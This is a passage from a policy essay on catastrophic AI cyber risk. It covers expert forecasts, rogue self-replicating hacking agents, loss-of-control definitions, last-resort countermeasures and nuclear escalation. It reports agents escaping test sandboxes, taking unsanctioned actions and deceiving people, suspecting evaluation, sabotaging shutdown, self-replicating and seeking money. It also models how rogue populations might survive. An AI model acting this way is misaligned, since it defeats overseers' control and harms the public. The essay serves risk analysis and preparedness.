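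The claims also predate AI agents that can carry out most of an attack. If AI made events of every size six times as frequent, the same factor used for damage in the invented example, the 127-year interval would shrink to 21 years even if the exponent stayed the same.

### What 272 experts expected

Where past losses are a poor guide, researchers can ask experts how likely extreme harm is. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 AI experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and can then revise their own. For each of 24 risks, experts in that risk divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100bn in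 financial loss, or intangible harm on a comparable scale, such as a global collapse of democracy.

Experts' average estimate of the probability of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks by 2030 was 21.0 per cent (95 per cent interval 15.1 to 27.5) if governments and organisations added no new safeguards, and 12 per cent with "pragmatic" safeguards. The interval shows how much the average might change with another sample of similar experts, but it doesn't measure whether their estimates are accurate. Of the 272 experts, 84 claimed expertise in this risk.

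The 21 per cent forecast covers biological, chemical, nuclear and autonomous weapons as well as cyberattacks, and the study gives no separate figure for cyberattacks. The experts also seem to have read the threshold differently. One wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already far exceed the catastrophic level of $20bn a year, which is $100bn spread over five years. This expert was apparently adding up ordinary losses, while others may have pictured a single disaster. For comparison, the insurance curve with an exponent of 0.74 implies about a 6 per cent chance of a single $100bn cyber event in five years, before any effect of AI.

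The survey format may have raised the low probabilities. Even with safeguards, the experts gave each of the 24 risks, including users' exposure to toxic content, at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. Someone dividing 100 points among five boxes may put a few in each out of caution. A few extra points matter little if the true probability is 50 per cent, but they make a probability of 0.5 per cent look several times larger. Montgomery and Nelson describe the opposite habit, rounding small probabilities down to zero. Saeri and colleagues add that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than proven forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried.

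The drop from 21 to 12 per cent resembles the conditional forecasts that Sarma and colleagues want. But the researchers deliberately left "pragmatic" vague to avoid steering the answers, so each expert may have imagined different safeguards, and a minister can't tell which policy would produce the drop.

### The dispute over false precision

A figure such as 21.0 per cent looks like a measurement even when it summarises guesses, so a reader who sees only the result may trust it too much. The SaferAI papers provide good evidence for this objection. One of the nine experts, apparently overlooking the starting figure, estimated that a factor would be a third as large with AI as without it. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and think the comparisons between scenarios and factors are more useful.

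Murray and colleagues reply that leaving out the numbers would only hide the guesses. Two experts can agree that AI will "significantly" increase ransomware when one means 20 per cent and the other means tenfold. If they have to estimate each of the four factors, they can see whether they disagree about the number of attackers or the chance of success, and look for evidence on that point. Murray and colleagues add that numbers can be proved wrong. If a model predicts ten times the damage and yearly losses do not visibly rise, somebody has to review its assumptions. They point to aviation, where the American regulator requires that failures that would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

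The reply is convincing for common attacks. In the invented example, AI raises successful attacks from 10 to 60 a year, and one year of good records would show whether that had happened. The difficulty that Ukraine illustrated remains, because better defences might keep losses flat.

The reply is much weaker for rare, very costly attacks because, as with Brier scores, too few occur to show which estimate is better. If one model gave a £10bn attack a 0.5 per cent chance each year and another gave it 3 per cent, a decade without one would only slightly favour the first. Aviation engineers can test components and learn from an enormous number of flights, but only a few dozen cyber catastrophes have been recorded.

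Explicit assumptions are still useful because they show how much the answer depends on something nobody knows. Murray and colleagues suggest giving decision-makers the probability that losses will exceed a given amount, alongside the expected loss. For rare attacks, that probability should be calculated for a range of exponents. If ten incidents a year cost more than £10m, a loss of more than £10bn would occur about once a century with an exponent of 1 and once in 3,200 years with an exponent of 1.5. If a ministry would buy the same protection in both cases, it does not need to know which exponent is right.

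## The shift from controlled to self-sustaining AI agents

SaferAI's loss estimates all assume an attacker who chose a target and could call off the attack. Ee and colleagues also considered attacks that nobody could call off. They are mainly concerned about self-sustaining agents, which obtain enough money and computing power to keep running without their operators. They expect early HACCAs that escape control to stop running before they do much damage, and they treat a lasting population of them as a tail risk. They still want governments to prepare, because the shift to self-sustaining agents may not be visible in advance, and such agents could soon become difficult to shut down.

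They illustrate this with a scenario set in 2029. American intelligence agencies test a prototype HACCA in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and give it access to its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, so it can practise making backups. It finds a flaw in the sandbox and gets into the agencies' classified network, where nobody notices it for many hours. Staff spend weeks removing it and resume work once they stop detecting it. Months later, a new hacking group starts attacking cloud companies. Western researchers blame China until Chinese researchers report attacks on their companies too. The agencies recognise their prototype's methods but can't tell the public.

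The scenario never explains how the prototype got from a classified network to the public internet, which is its hardest step. The quiet months are more realistic. Suppose the agencies think there is a 20 per cent chance that a copy survived the clean-up, and a 70 per cent chance that a surviving copy would go unnoticed for three months. After three quiet months, the probability that a copy survived is still (0.2 × 0.7) ÷ (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8), or about 15 per cent.

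### When an escape becomes a loss of control

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben et al., 2025) sorts incidents by how much damage they do and how hard they are to stop. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, but people can contain it fairly easily. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult and perhaps very costly to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction. An incident counts as bounded loss of control rather than a deviation if its economic damage reaches the level at which the US government treats an event as a national one.

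Official definitions of loss of control differ on whether people could recover from it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves that possibility open, while the International AI Safety Report, a review by a large group of experts, limits the term to cases with no clear way to regain control. Stix and colleagues worry that without a clear definition, people will raise false alarms over small incidents and miss the early signs of large ones.

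By their measure, the 2029 escape counts as a deviation on the first weekend and could become bounded loss of control months later, even if no particular event marks the change. Their categories also have no obvious place for an agent that is very hard to remove but has done little harm so far. Governments would most want to know about such an agent, because they might still have time to act.

### Escaping the operator's direction

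Ee and colleagues describe three ways an operator could lose control. The agent's goals may differ from what the operator intended. For example, a HACCA sent to disrupt a military network might spread to civilian systems and shut down hospitals. An enemy may also take over the agent's communications and turn it against its owner. Finally, several agents may interact in ways nobody planned, as automated trading programs did in the 2010 stock market "flash crash". Researchers have shown in experiments that outsiders can plant hidden triggers in a model or use prompts to bypass its safeguards, so an operator could lose control of an agent even if it had developed no goals of its own.

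In the summer of 2026, several agents went beyond their instructions on real networks. The escape that Booz Allen described involved two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, that were trying to solve a hacking exercise. According to *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, the models broke into the production database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They took about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. The weakness in their sandbox was not new, but earlier models had met the same obstacle and given up. OpenAI therefore had a record of safe tests until a model was capable or persistent enough to get through.

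AISI discovered another case on 28 July. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber range exercise. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious one, the agent tried to trick the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some of their safeguards, so this was not an escape. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had begun three days earlier.

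The AISI case is also evidence that agents can interact in unplanned ways. Although nobody had set the agents up to cooperate, one left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

In all these cases the agents were apparently trying to finish their assigned task, or to look as if they had, and none was seeking independence. That is reassuring about agents whose task ends when they solve a puzzle, but much less so about an agent whose task is to stay inside foreign networks for months. Newer models don't necessarily behave better. In September AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks through other people's software more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Such tests are less likely to reveal dangerous behaviour when models suspect they are being tested. IST's *What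 Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Claude Mythos Preview privately suspected this in about 29 per cent of transcripts from its main behavioural tests.

### Making working copies

An agent that runs on one machine stops when somebody switches the machine off, so to last it needs copies on other machines. In 2025 AISI published RepliBench, which tests the skills an agent needs to copy itself: obtaining computing power and the model's weights, installing the weights on new machines, and staying there. AISI tested each skill separately, using simulated payment services and cloud companies where possible. A model that can't do all the tasks probably can't replicate, but one that can may still fail to combine them.

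Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that models' success rates on AISI's replication tests rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. AISI still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computers. It had no evidence that any model had spontaneously tried to replicate.

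*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation Palisade, tested the whole process. The researchers told an agent to break into another computer and install a working copy of a model there. Agents running on Claude or GPT had to copy Qwen, whose weights anyone can download, because outsiders don't have the weights of Claude or GPT.

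| Model | Released | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

These figures exclude runs in which the model refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, so it produced a copy in only 15 per cent of all its runs. Qwen models could also copy themselves. A fairly small one, running on a single data-centre chip, succeeded in 33 per cent of the runs it did not refuse. In another experiment, this model spread without human help from one machine to three others, across three continents, in 2 hours 41 minutes before the researchers stopped it.

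The targets were very easy, each with one simple flaw and no other defences. The researchers also supplied machines with the powerful chips the model needed, which most computers that a real agent could break into don't have. Success rates also fell along the chain. A larger Qwen model produced a working copy in 19 per cent of runs at the first step, 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third, although the targets also differed. With one attempt at each step, it would complete all three about once in a thousand tries.

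However, a copy can make more than one attempt. At a 19 per cent success rate, a copy replaces itself if it makes an average of at least six attempts before defenders remove it. At 6 per cent, it needs 17. Defenders therefore don't have to stop every attempt, as long as they find each copy before it has made too many.

### Covering its costs

An agent can rent computers or steal them, but renting takes money, and the owner of a stolen machine may take it back. There is very little public evidence on whether agents can earn money. One of the few real cases comes from Anthropic's review of 141,006 of its own test runs after the Hugging Face disclosure. Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems after reaching the internet through a misconfigured test environment. In one of them, IST recounts, Claude needed a phone number to register an account.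 It tried and failed to get money to buy the number, then found a free way to register.

A single failed purchase is weak evidence that early agents would run out of resources, especially because the agent was trying to solve an exercise and had no reason to build up an income. AISI's finding about computing power is better evidence, though it predates the strongest models of 2026.

It may be hard to tell whether an agent is covering its costs, even when it is being observed. Suppose a copy costs $500 a week to run and earns $400. If it starts with $10,000 of stolen money, it can cover the $100 weekly loss for 100 weeks, so to an outsider it will look self-sustaining for nearly two years.

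The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Ee and colleagues mention that North Korean hackers tried to steal $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank and got $81 million. At $500 a week per copy, $81 million would run 100 copies of an agent for about 30 years. The agent would still have to spend the money without getting caught, which may be harder than stealing it. But if it could, one lucky theft would immediately solve its money problem, without any improvement in skill that a test could have detected beforehand.

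### Keeping to its objectives

An agent that stopped pursuing its own aims would be a much smaller threat, however long it ran. Ee and colleagues point out that a HACCA's objectives could drift, because they probably wouldn't be fixed in its code as a worm's are. The researchers don't know whether drift would make an agent more or less dangerous. The agent might lose the harmful aim that made it go rogue, or whatever caused the original failure might push it further in the same direction.

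Copying alone need not cause drift. In the Palisade chain, each copy received the same weights and written instructions. Drift is more likely if copies learn or change as they spread. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) found that small language models can reproduce with random changes and evolve. Selection improved the models and adapted them to narrow niches. It also reduced the rate of random changes. A model can reduce its own rate to zero, which may end its evolution.

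A rogue agent therefore faces a trade-off between keeping its objectives and adapting to new defences. Exact copies can't adapt. If the copies can change, the ones that spread best will become the most common over time, whatever the operator originally wanted.

The Hugging Face episode shows that agents can stick to one narrow task for four and a half days, but a rogue agent would need to do so for months. An agent that did keep to its objectives would probably be pursuing the military or intelligence aims it was built for. Ee and colleagues think an agent that pursued a crude aim, such as acquiring resources whatever the consequences, would probably fail but could still do enormous damage. They worry more about an agent that patiently pursued a destructive aim because, unlike a state, it would not be restrained by fear of retaliation.

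### Withstanding the operator and the authorities

Operators have sometimes been able to stop their own malicious software. WannaCry and the Mozi botnet, a network of hijacked devices, both had kill switches, or built-in ways to disable them. A rogue HACCA would have to lack a kill switch, disable it, or belong to somebody who refused to use it. A good kill switch is hard to build because it has to work against a capable agent without letting an enemy use it to disable or capture the agent.

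Some models have interfered with shutdown in laboratory tests. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) describes a Palisade experiment in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs to finish a task. Clearer instructions that shutdown took priority reduced the sabotage but did not end it for every model. The mechanism was a small program the model could access, so the result shows that a model may resist shutdown, but not that it could keep running if a cloud company cut off its machines.

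Police have had mixed success against networks of criminal software. Large botnets have stayed active for years despite repeated action against them, and online drug markets returned within months of the closure of Silk Road, the best-known one. Cloud companies, police forces and rival governments would have to find and stop every copy of a rogue HACCA to remove it for good, because a single surviving copy might rebuild the rest.

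Authorities can find a population of AI agents more easily than most botnets, because capable AI models need powerful chips that use a lot of electricity, while a botnet can run on cheap cameras and home routers. This advantage will shrink if capable models come to run on ordinary computers.

### Why the threshold is hard to foresee

A simple invented model shows how little warning there might be. Suppose 100 copies of an agent are running. Every week they set up new copies, and some existing copies disappear because they run out of money, break down or get caught.

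| New copies per week | Copies lost per week | Copies after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 20% | 35 |
| 20% | 20% | 100 |
| 22% | 20% | 280 |
| 30% | 20% | 14,200 |
| 22% | 24% | 35 |

If a population of 100 copies adds 18 per cent and loses 20 per cent each week, about 35 remain after a year (100 × 0.98⁵²). If it adds 22 per cent instead, there are about 280 (100 × 1.02⁵²). A small gain in ability has turned a problem that goes away by itself into one that gets worse. If the rate of adding copies rose as fast as the hacking time horizons that AISI measured, doubling every 4.7 months, it would go from 18 to 22 per cent in about six weeks.

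Observers would find it hard to tell which side of the threshold a population was on. After ten weeks, the shrinking population would have about 82 copies and the growing one about 122, but chance would typically move either figure by about 20. This comparison also assumes a complete count, and investigators would probably find only some of the copies.

Earlier escapes would also be a poor guide to whether an agent had crossed the threshold, because several could fail in a row even if it had. If a single copy gets out and can add 22 per cent a week while losing 20 per cent, it and all its descendants will still die out by chance about nine times in ten. If ten copies get out, they will all die out a little over a third of the time.

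The model gives less support to the other half of Ee and colleagues' claim, that there would be little time to act afterwards. A population growing by 2 per cent a week takes 35 weeks to double. Authorities who noticed it would have months to respond, and they would only need to raise weekly losses from 20 to 24 per cent to make it shrink again.

They would have much less time if ability jumped suddenly. In the Palisade tests, the success rate rose from 16 to 81 per cent between two versions of Claude released three months apart. If the rate of adding copies rose in the same proportion, from 18 to about 90 per cent a week, the population would go from shrinking slowly to doubling every nine days. That growth couldn't last long, because the copies would run out of machines that are easy to compromise. Even so, the short window that Ee and colleagues fear is most plausible just after the release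 or theft of a much better model.

### Why numbers might stay low

Sceptics have a good case that early rogue agents would not last. The agents would struggle to find money and suitable machines, their aims might drift, and police and cloud companies would keep removing them. Ee and colleagues take this seriously, and describe one possible outcome in which rogue agents become the "roaches of the internet", overrunning unprotected computers but never growing beyond a stable number. They add that even this may overestimate how far the agents would spread, since suitable computers may be scarce and other agents might compete for them.

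Growth would also make the agents easier to notice. A few copies on rented machines might escape attention, but thousands would leave victims and unpaid bills. In the invented model, weekly losses stay at 20 per cent however large the population gets, but real losses would probably rise as the authorities took more interest.

An escaped agent also could not easily improve, because training a leading model from scratch takes the resources of a major AI company. Hintze found that the best models can write small programs that replicate and evolve, but that it is not yet technically or economically feasible for a large model to reproduce by teaching its offspring.

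The sceptics are probably right about late 2026. Their argument depends on defenders improving faster than the agents and being able to reach the computers the agents use. Ee and colleagues describe how each condition could fail.

The first could fail if somebody found a cheap method of continual learning, which would let a model keep improving from experience after training. A rogue agent could then use its improved abilities to acquire more resources, and use those to learn more. Defenders might still keep up, because AI companies could use the same method with far more money and no need for secrecy. But companies have to test their systems for safety and reliability before using them, which could slow them down.

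An agent might also improve without learning anything, by switching to a better public model. AISI found in 2026 that recent models with publicly available weights matched the hacking ability of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. In the Palisade tests, some agents downloaded a public model without being told to, when they could have copied the one on their machine. An agent that switches might not keep its objectives, though, because the new model would receive them only as written instructions and might refuse to follow them. The larger Qwen model refused in 77 of its 124 runs.

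The sceptics' other condition would fail if a state protected the agents. Where a government is weak, an agent might pay corrupt officials or militias to leave its computers alone, much as scam centres in Myanmar pay local militias. A pariah state such as North Korea, which already funds its weapons programmes through cybercrime, might see a rogue agent as a source of income. In the invented model, protection that cut weekly losses from 20 to 5 per cent would let the population grow even if it added only 6 per cent a week, which means that far less capable agents could survive.

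Ee and colleagues consider this highly speculative. To make such a deal, an agent would need diplomatic skill well beyond the HACCA threshold. It would probably have to pose as a human group or recruit people to represent it, and it would have to resist major powers that might prefer to take it over. A government that sheltered an agent would risk threats from other countries and betrayal by the agent itself. But a criminal group that already had official protection could run agents under that protection, without the AI having to negotiate, and then lose control of them.

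### Warning indicators

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose seven warning indicators for loss of control: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of the wrong goal, and drift in a model's behaviour. They combine these into levels from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (the means of control have failed and harm is widespread). Signs that appear only in research count as Level 1, and isolated incidents in real use as Level 2. They warn that dangerous systems may already be in large-scale use by Level 4, so a government that waited until then would probably act too late.

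The levels are not straightforward to apply. IST rated the incidents of summer 2026 as Level 2, but its definition of Level 3 includes cases in which two or more indicators appear in the same system. It found three in the AISI incident: deception, manipulation and unauthorised acquisition of resources. On a plain reading, that incident belongs at Level 3 or higher. The wording matters because a trigger is useful only if people can agree on whether it has been reached.

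The seven indicators also measure misbehaviour better than they measure whether an agent could survive alone. A deceptive agent may be unable to pay for a single computer. To see the shift coming, governments would need measurements that correspond to the conditions for it, along the lines of these suggestions:

| Warning indicator | Level at which to start a review |
|---|---|
| Share of its running costs that an agent earns in a test with realistic prices | Half |
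| New copies that each copy makes before active defenders remove it | One for every two copies |
| Time for which an agent keeps to its task without instructions | As long as defenders usually take to find an intruder |
| Cheapest hardware on which a capable agent can run | A good home computer |

The first two levels are well below the point at which an agent could sustain itself. If abilities double every 4.7 months, a review that starts when agents are at half the necessary level leaves about five months before they reach it, while one that starts at 90 per cent leaves three weeks.

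Most existing tests don't measure these things, because they have no realistic prices and nobody trying to remove the agent. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) partly addresses this gap by describing a test in which an automated process periodically shuts down some of the services an agent is running, to see whether the agent makes copies under that threat.

Some companies have meanwhile weakened their triggers. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's safety policy originally required stronger safeguards for a model that could replicate on its own. Anthropic reduced this to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved replication to a category that it studies but does not use to hold back releases. Both companies can still test for the ability, but a positive result no longer triggers the actions they had committed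 to.

Governments can also track what people allow agents to do. Stix and colleagues recommend this because researchers don't yet understand well which abilities and tendencies lead to loss of control. It is easier to find out how many agents can spend money, rent computers or access their own weights. IST found that in each of the summer 2026 incidents, some safeguards were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. The testers could have checked for all three conditions before starting.

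### RAND's study of last resorts

If the warnings failed, governments would have few good ways to remove a rogue AI that had spread around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, 2025), examined three options that the United States might conceivably carry out alone and at short notice. It considered only the most extreme case, in which the AI was an imminent threat to human well-being on a large scale and to the survival of the American government.

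The most drastic option is to set off nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimated that covering the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Even then the data centres might survive, because buildings weaken the pulse, and metal walls without windows reduce it tenfold. The power grid would be more vulnerable, and people might need it more than the AI did. To other nuclear powers, the explosions would look exactly like a first strike, and those countries might respond with nuclear weapons.

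Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but probably impossible to do completely. One approach is to stop the largest network operators from directing traffic, but the US government would need control of nearly all of them at once, and most are probably based abroad. Another is to disable the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. This is more practical because nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers are headquartered in the United States. But stored copies of its records would keep much of the system working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

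Physically disconnecting the network would mean disabling more than 1,000 exchange points and some 600 undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but the rest could take other routes. None of these shutdowns would remove the AI from the machines it already occupied. People would have to remove it without the internet and, like the sites that disconnected during the Morris worm, could not receive fixes over the network.

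The third option is to fight AI with AI. One type of program, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself across networks and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. Another would find the rogue AI and delete it. Both are speculative, and either could also get out of control.

Vermeer concluded that none of the three was likely to be reliable, that governments should coordinate their plans before a crisis, and that preventing this situation mattered most. But his pessimism applies to a late stage. He deliberately left out local measures, such as isolating networks or cutting power to a data centre, which he thought were probably critical to any wider strategy. Those measures work best while there are few agents and their number is growing slowly. In the invented model, a sweep that removed 90 of the 100 copies would set the population back by more than two years if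 it grew by 2 per cent a week, but by less than six months if it grew by 10 per cent.

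## A cyber crisis between nuclear powers

An AI agent could also cause a catastrophe while its operators still control it. For example, if two nuclear powers were close to war, one might send an agent into the other's military networks to delay the other's troops. If the agent got into a system that also serves the nuclear forces, the defenders might find it there and fear that the enemy was about to destroy their missiles. In Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, researchers from the think tank IAPS call this kind of inadvertent escalation perhaps the most consequential risk from such agents. They do not expect HACCAs to make states more willing to start a nuclear crisis deliberately.

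### Military systems with two jobs

A state controls its nuclear forces through nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. These systems depend on satellites and networks that often also serve conventional forces, an overlap specialists call entanglement. They also depend increasingly on commercial software.

A country might use the same satellites to detect short-range missiles in a regional war and nuclear missiles heading for its cities. An enemy might hack the satellites' ground stations to gain an advantage in the regional war, or to blind the satellites before a nuclear first strike meant to destroy the country's weapons before it could use them. The defenders can see that someone has got in, but not why. Even a spy who only wants to read the data may have enough access to switch the system off. If the defenders think they are about to lose their nuclear weapons, they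 have a reason to use them first.

American NC3 has had serious flaws. In the 1990s a firewall weakness could have let outsiders send launch orders to missile submarines in the Atlantic, and weaknesses found in the 2010s could have disabled nuclear weapons or stopped their crews from monitoring them. Senior American commanders have nonetheless judged the cyber threat to the present systems "fairly minimal", because much of the equipment is old and has few connections. Modernisation will weaken that protection. Commanders want to combine data from many sensors and coordinate all their forces in real time, and each link this requires gives an intruder another way in. The danger therefore depends on how governments rebuild their nuclear forces as well as on how fast AI improves.

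How a government should interpret an intrusion also depends on when defenders find it. Suppose that in a crisis there is a 1 per cent chance that the enemy is planning a first strike. Suppose also that defenders would find an intruder near NC3 before 90 per cent of first strikes, but also in 5 per cent of crises in which nobody plans one, because of spying or accidents. Finding an intruder then raises the probability of a planned strike to (0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 15 per cent. In quiet times, when the initial probability might be one in 10,000, the same discovery raises it to only about 0.2 per cent. A government could therefore reasonably treat an intrusion as routine spying in quiet times but as possible preparation for a first strike during a crisis.

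### How long leaders would have to respond

The IAPS researchers compare three ways an attack by HACCAs might lead to a nuclear crisis. They focus most on whether leaders would have time to find out what had happened and de-escalate.

| Target | What HACCAs would change | Time to step back |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian systems, such as banks and hospitals | Disruption could be more severe | Probably enough for governments to calm the crisis |
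| Critical infrastructure, such as ports and power grids | Physical damage could be greater | Matters less, because the attacker is probably ready for a conventional war already |
| Conventional military systems tied to NC3 | More operations, with less predictable effects | Possibly minutes |

"Forecasting AI Cyber Capabilities to Prepare for Unlikely, High-Consequence Events" presents the third case as the most worrying. A Russian intercontinental missile takes about 25 minutes to reach the United States. In that time the Americans would have to detect the launch, judge whether the attack was aimed at US missile fields, decide whether to fire the missiles there before they were destroyed, and carry out the order.

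Leaders who find an intruder when no missile is in the air are not bound by this 25-minute limit and can still call the other government. But they may begin to doubt that their sensors would show a launch or that their orders would get through. As a natural precaution, they might put their nuclear forces on higher alert. The other side would see the alert without knowing the reason for it, and might raise its own. Two governments that had days to talk could end up with only minutes, even if the agent did nothing more after it was discovered.

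In slower crises, doubt about who attacked can hold leaders back. The Republic of Agora (2025) describes an exercise in which players facing simulated Chinese and Russian attacks held off retaliating because they were unsure who was responsible. "We need to sort of hurry up and wait," one of them said. Waiting is sensible when an attack cuts power, but it is much harder when the intruder is in a missile-warning system, because few states would have the skill or the motive to be there, and waiting could mean losing the means to respond.

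The table probably oversimplifies attacks on infrastructure. Russia disabled the Viasat network an hour before invading Ukraine, which fits the idea that a state willing to do such damage has already chosen war. But a state might also disrupt ports or power to get its way without a war. After a Taiwan simulation in the autumn of 2026, the organisers warned Washington to prepare for attacks that would disrupt civilian services and put pressure on Taipei without setting off open conflict (DiMolfetta 2026, *Recent Taiwan simulation highlights US cyberdefense gaps against China, experts warn*). Such a campaign could last for weeks, and military forces on both sides would be on alert throughout. An intrusion into an entangled system would be most dangerous then, so an attack on ports could lead to the third case even if the attacker had ruled out war.

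### Which states are most likely to cause an accident

According to the IAPS researchers, how likely a state is to set off a nuclear crisis by accident depends mainly on how well it knows the adversary's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) and how much risk it will accept. The United States and China have strong intelligence services and are better able to recognise which systems to avoid. A state with less knowledge is more likely to hit one by mistake, especially if its AI agents spread by themselves. Russia knows American and NATO nuclear forces well but has accepted more risk, as it showed with NotPetya and with its nuclear threats during the war in Ukraine. Criminals, terrorists and AI agents beyond anyone's control might have neither the knowledge nor a reason to be careful, and the victim could blame a rival state for their actions.

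Knowing which of an adversary's networks connect to its nuclear forces helps a state avoid them, but getting that knowledge is risky. The state usually has to spy on the networks, and its spies may need to enter the same systems that its later operations should avoid. If the adversary catches them, it will see the intrusion it fears most. The adversary could instead publish a list of systems that others must leave alone, but attackers could use the list to choose targets.

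The IAPS researchers want states to promise not to use HACCAs against NC3, and they want senior officials to approve high-risk operations in advance. A promise might restrain a government that knows which systems are off limits, but it would do little to stop an agent from attacking one by mistake, or a state from attacking a satellite that it considers conventional and its adversary considers nuclear.

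### Decades without escalation

States have hacked one another for decades, and it has rarely led to anything worse. No government treated even the NotPetya attack as a reason for war. Sceptics can reasonably ask why a nuclear crisis should be more likely now.

The IAPS researchers accept this record and give several reasons for it. War does far more harm than most cyberattacks. Rival governments can talk in a crisis. People have also run the operations, kept them limited, and been able to pause or cancel them.

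The destructiveness of war will restrain governments whatever tools they use, but the other restraints are less secure. Washington and Moscow set up a direct line after the Cuban missile crisis and extended it in 2013 to cover serious cyber incidents. After the invasion of Ukraine, the Kremlin indicated that the line was not in use. A HACCA would also operate without the people who could otherwise stop an operation in time. The IAPS researchers expect such agents to make attacks on military systems cheaper and therefore more common, and to fail in ways their operators understand less well than the failures of ordinary malware.

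A record without a nuclear crisis is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose states had carried out 3,000 operations against one another's military systems without causing a nuclear crisis. That would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a risk above about 1 in 1,000 per operation. At 100 operations a year, that risk would still mean one crisis every ten years on average. The true risk is probably far lower, but the record can't show how much lower.

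If each operation had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a crisis, 100 operations a year would create an annual risk of about 0.1 per cent. Ten times as many operations, each three times as likely to cause a crisis, would raise that to about 3 per cent. Nobody knows the real numbers. The calculation supports the IAPS researchers' claim that the risk would rise, but not any particular estimate of its size.

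However, if stray agents became common, finding one would be weaker evidence that the enemy planned a first strike. In the earlier example, suppose accidents and spying led defenders to find an intruder in 20 per cent of crises without a planned strike, rather than 5 per cent. The chance of a first strike, given a discovery, would then fall from 15 per cent to 4 per cent. But leaders would face such an alarm in about 21 per cent of crises, up from 6 per cent. To keep the total risk from rising, they would have to become less than a third as likely to overreact to each alarm. They could do that only if they knew how often agents stray, which nobody will know at first.

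How AI changes the risk of such a crisis depends largely on which of the attackers' difficulties it removes first. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) identifies three that have kept most cyber operations small: predicting an operation's effects, working within complicated secrecy rules, and assembling enough experts. Sulmeyer expects AI agents to make cyber operations much more useful for strategic ends, though AI will not ease all three difficulties equally. If AI supplies expertise before it improves prediction, states will launch many more operations without being any better able to foresee their effects. If agents learned to map a network reliably before changing anything on it, there could be more operations and fewer accidents.

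### RAND's Cyber Surprise exercise

American officials generally assume in their planning that the United States leads in AI. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) reports that Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, told participants at a July 2026 war game that China was three to five months behind. In RAND's Cyber Surprise exercise, by contrast, China suddenly fields a cyber AI better than anything the United States has.

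A sudden lead is dangerous partly because it may not last. In testimony to Congress covered by The Washington Times (2025), RAND raised the idea of a "splendid first cyber strike", an attack so complete that the victim could not hit back in kind. A state that believed it would have this ability for only a few months would be tempted to use it before losing it. Its rival, knowing this, would be tempted to act first, so a crisis could lead to war even if neither state wanted one at the start.

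RAND first applied this kind of exercise, which it calls "The Day After", to nuclear proliferation. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes a later exercise about attacks on information systems, which RAND ran six times between January and June 1995. The players faced a conflict set around the year 2000, in which Iran threatened Saudi Arabia and confronted the United States and its allies. RAND was not predicting this war, which never happened. The designers changed the exercise between runs to sharpen their ideas, so the runs were not repetitions of one test.

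Cyber Surprise belongs to a newer RAND series, *Infinite Potential*, about crises on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 two-hour sessions of nine scenarios in the series' first year. These totaled more than 1,400 player hours, or an average of 13 or 14 players per session. The players were policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. In the series' exercise about a robot insurgency, which Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran four times, players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president in a crisis.

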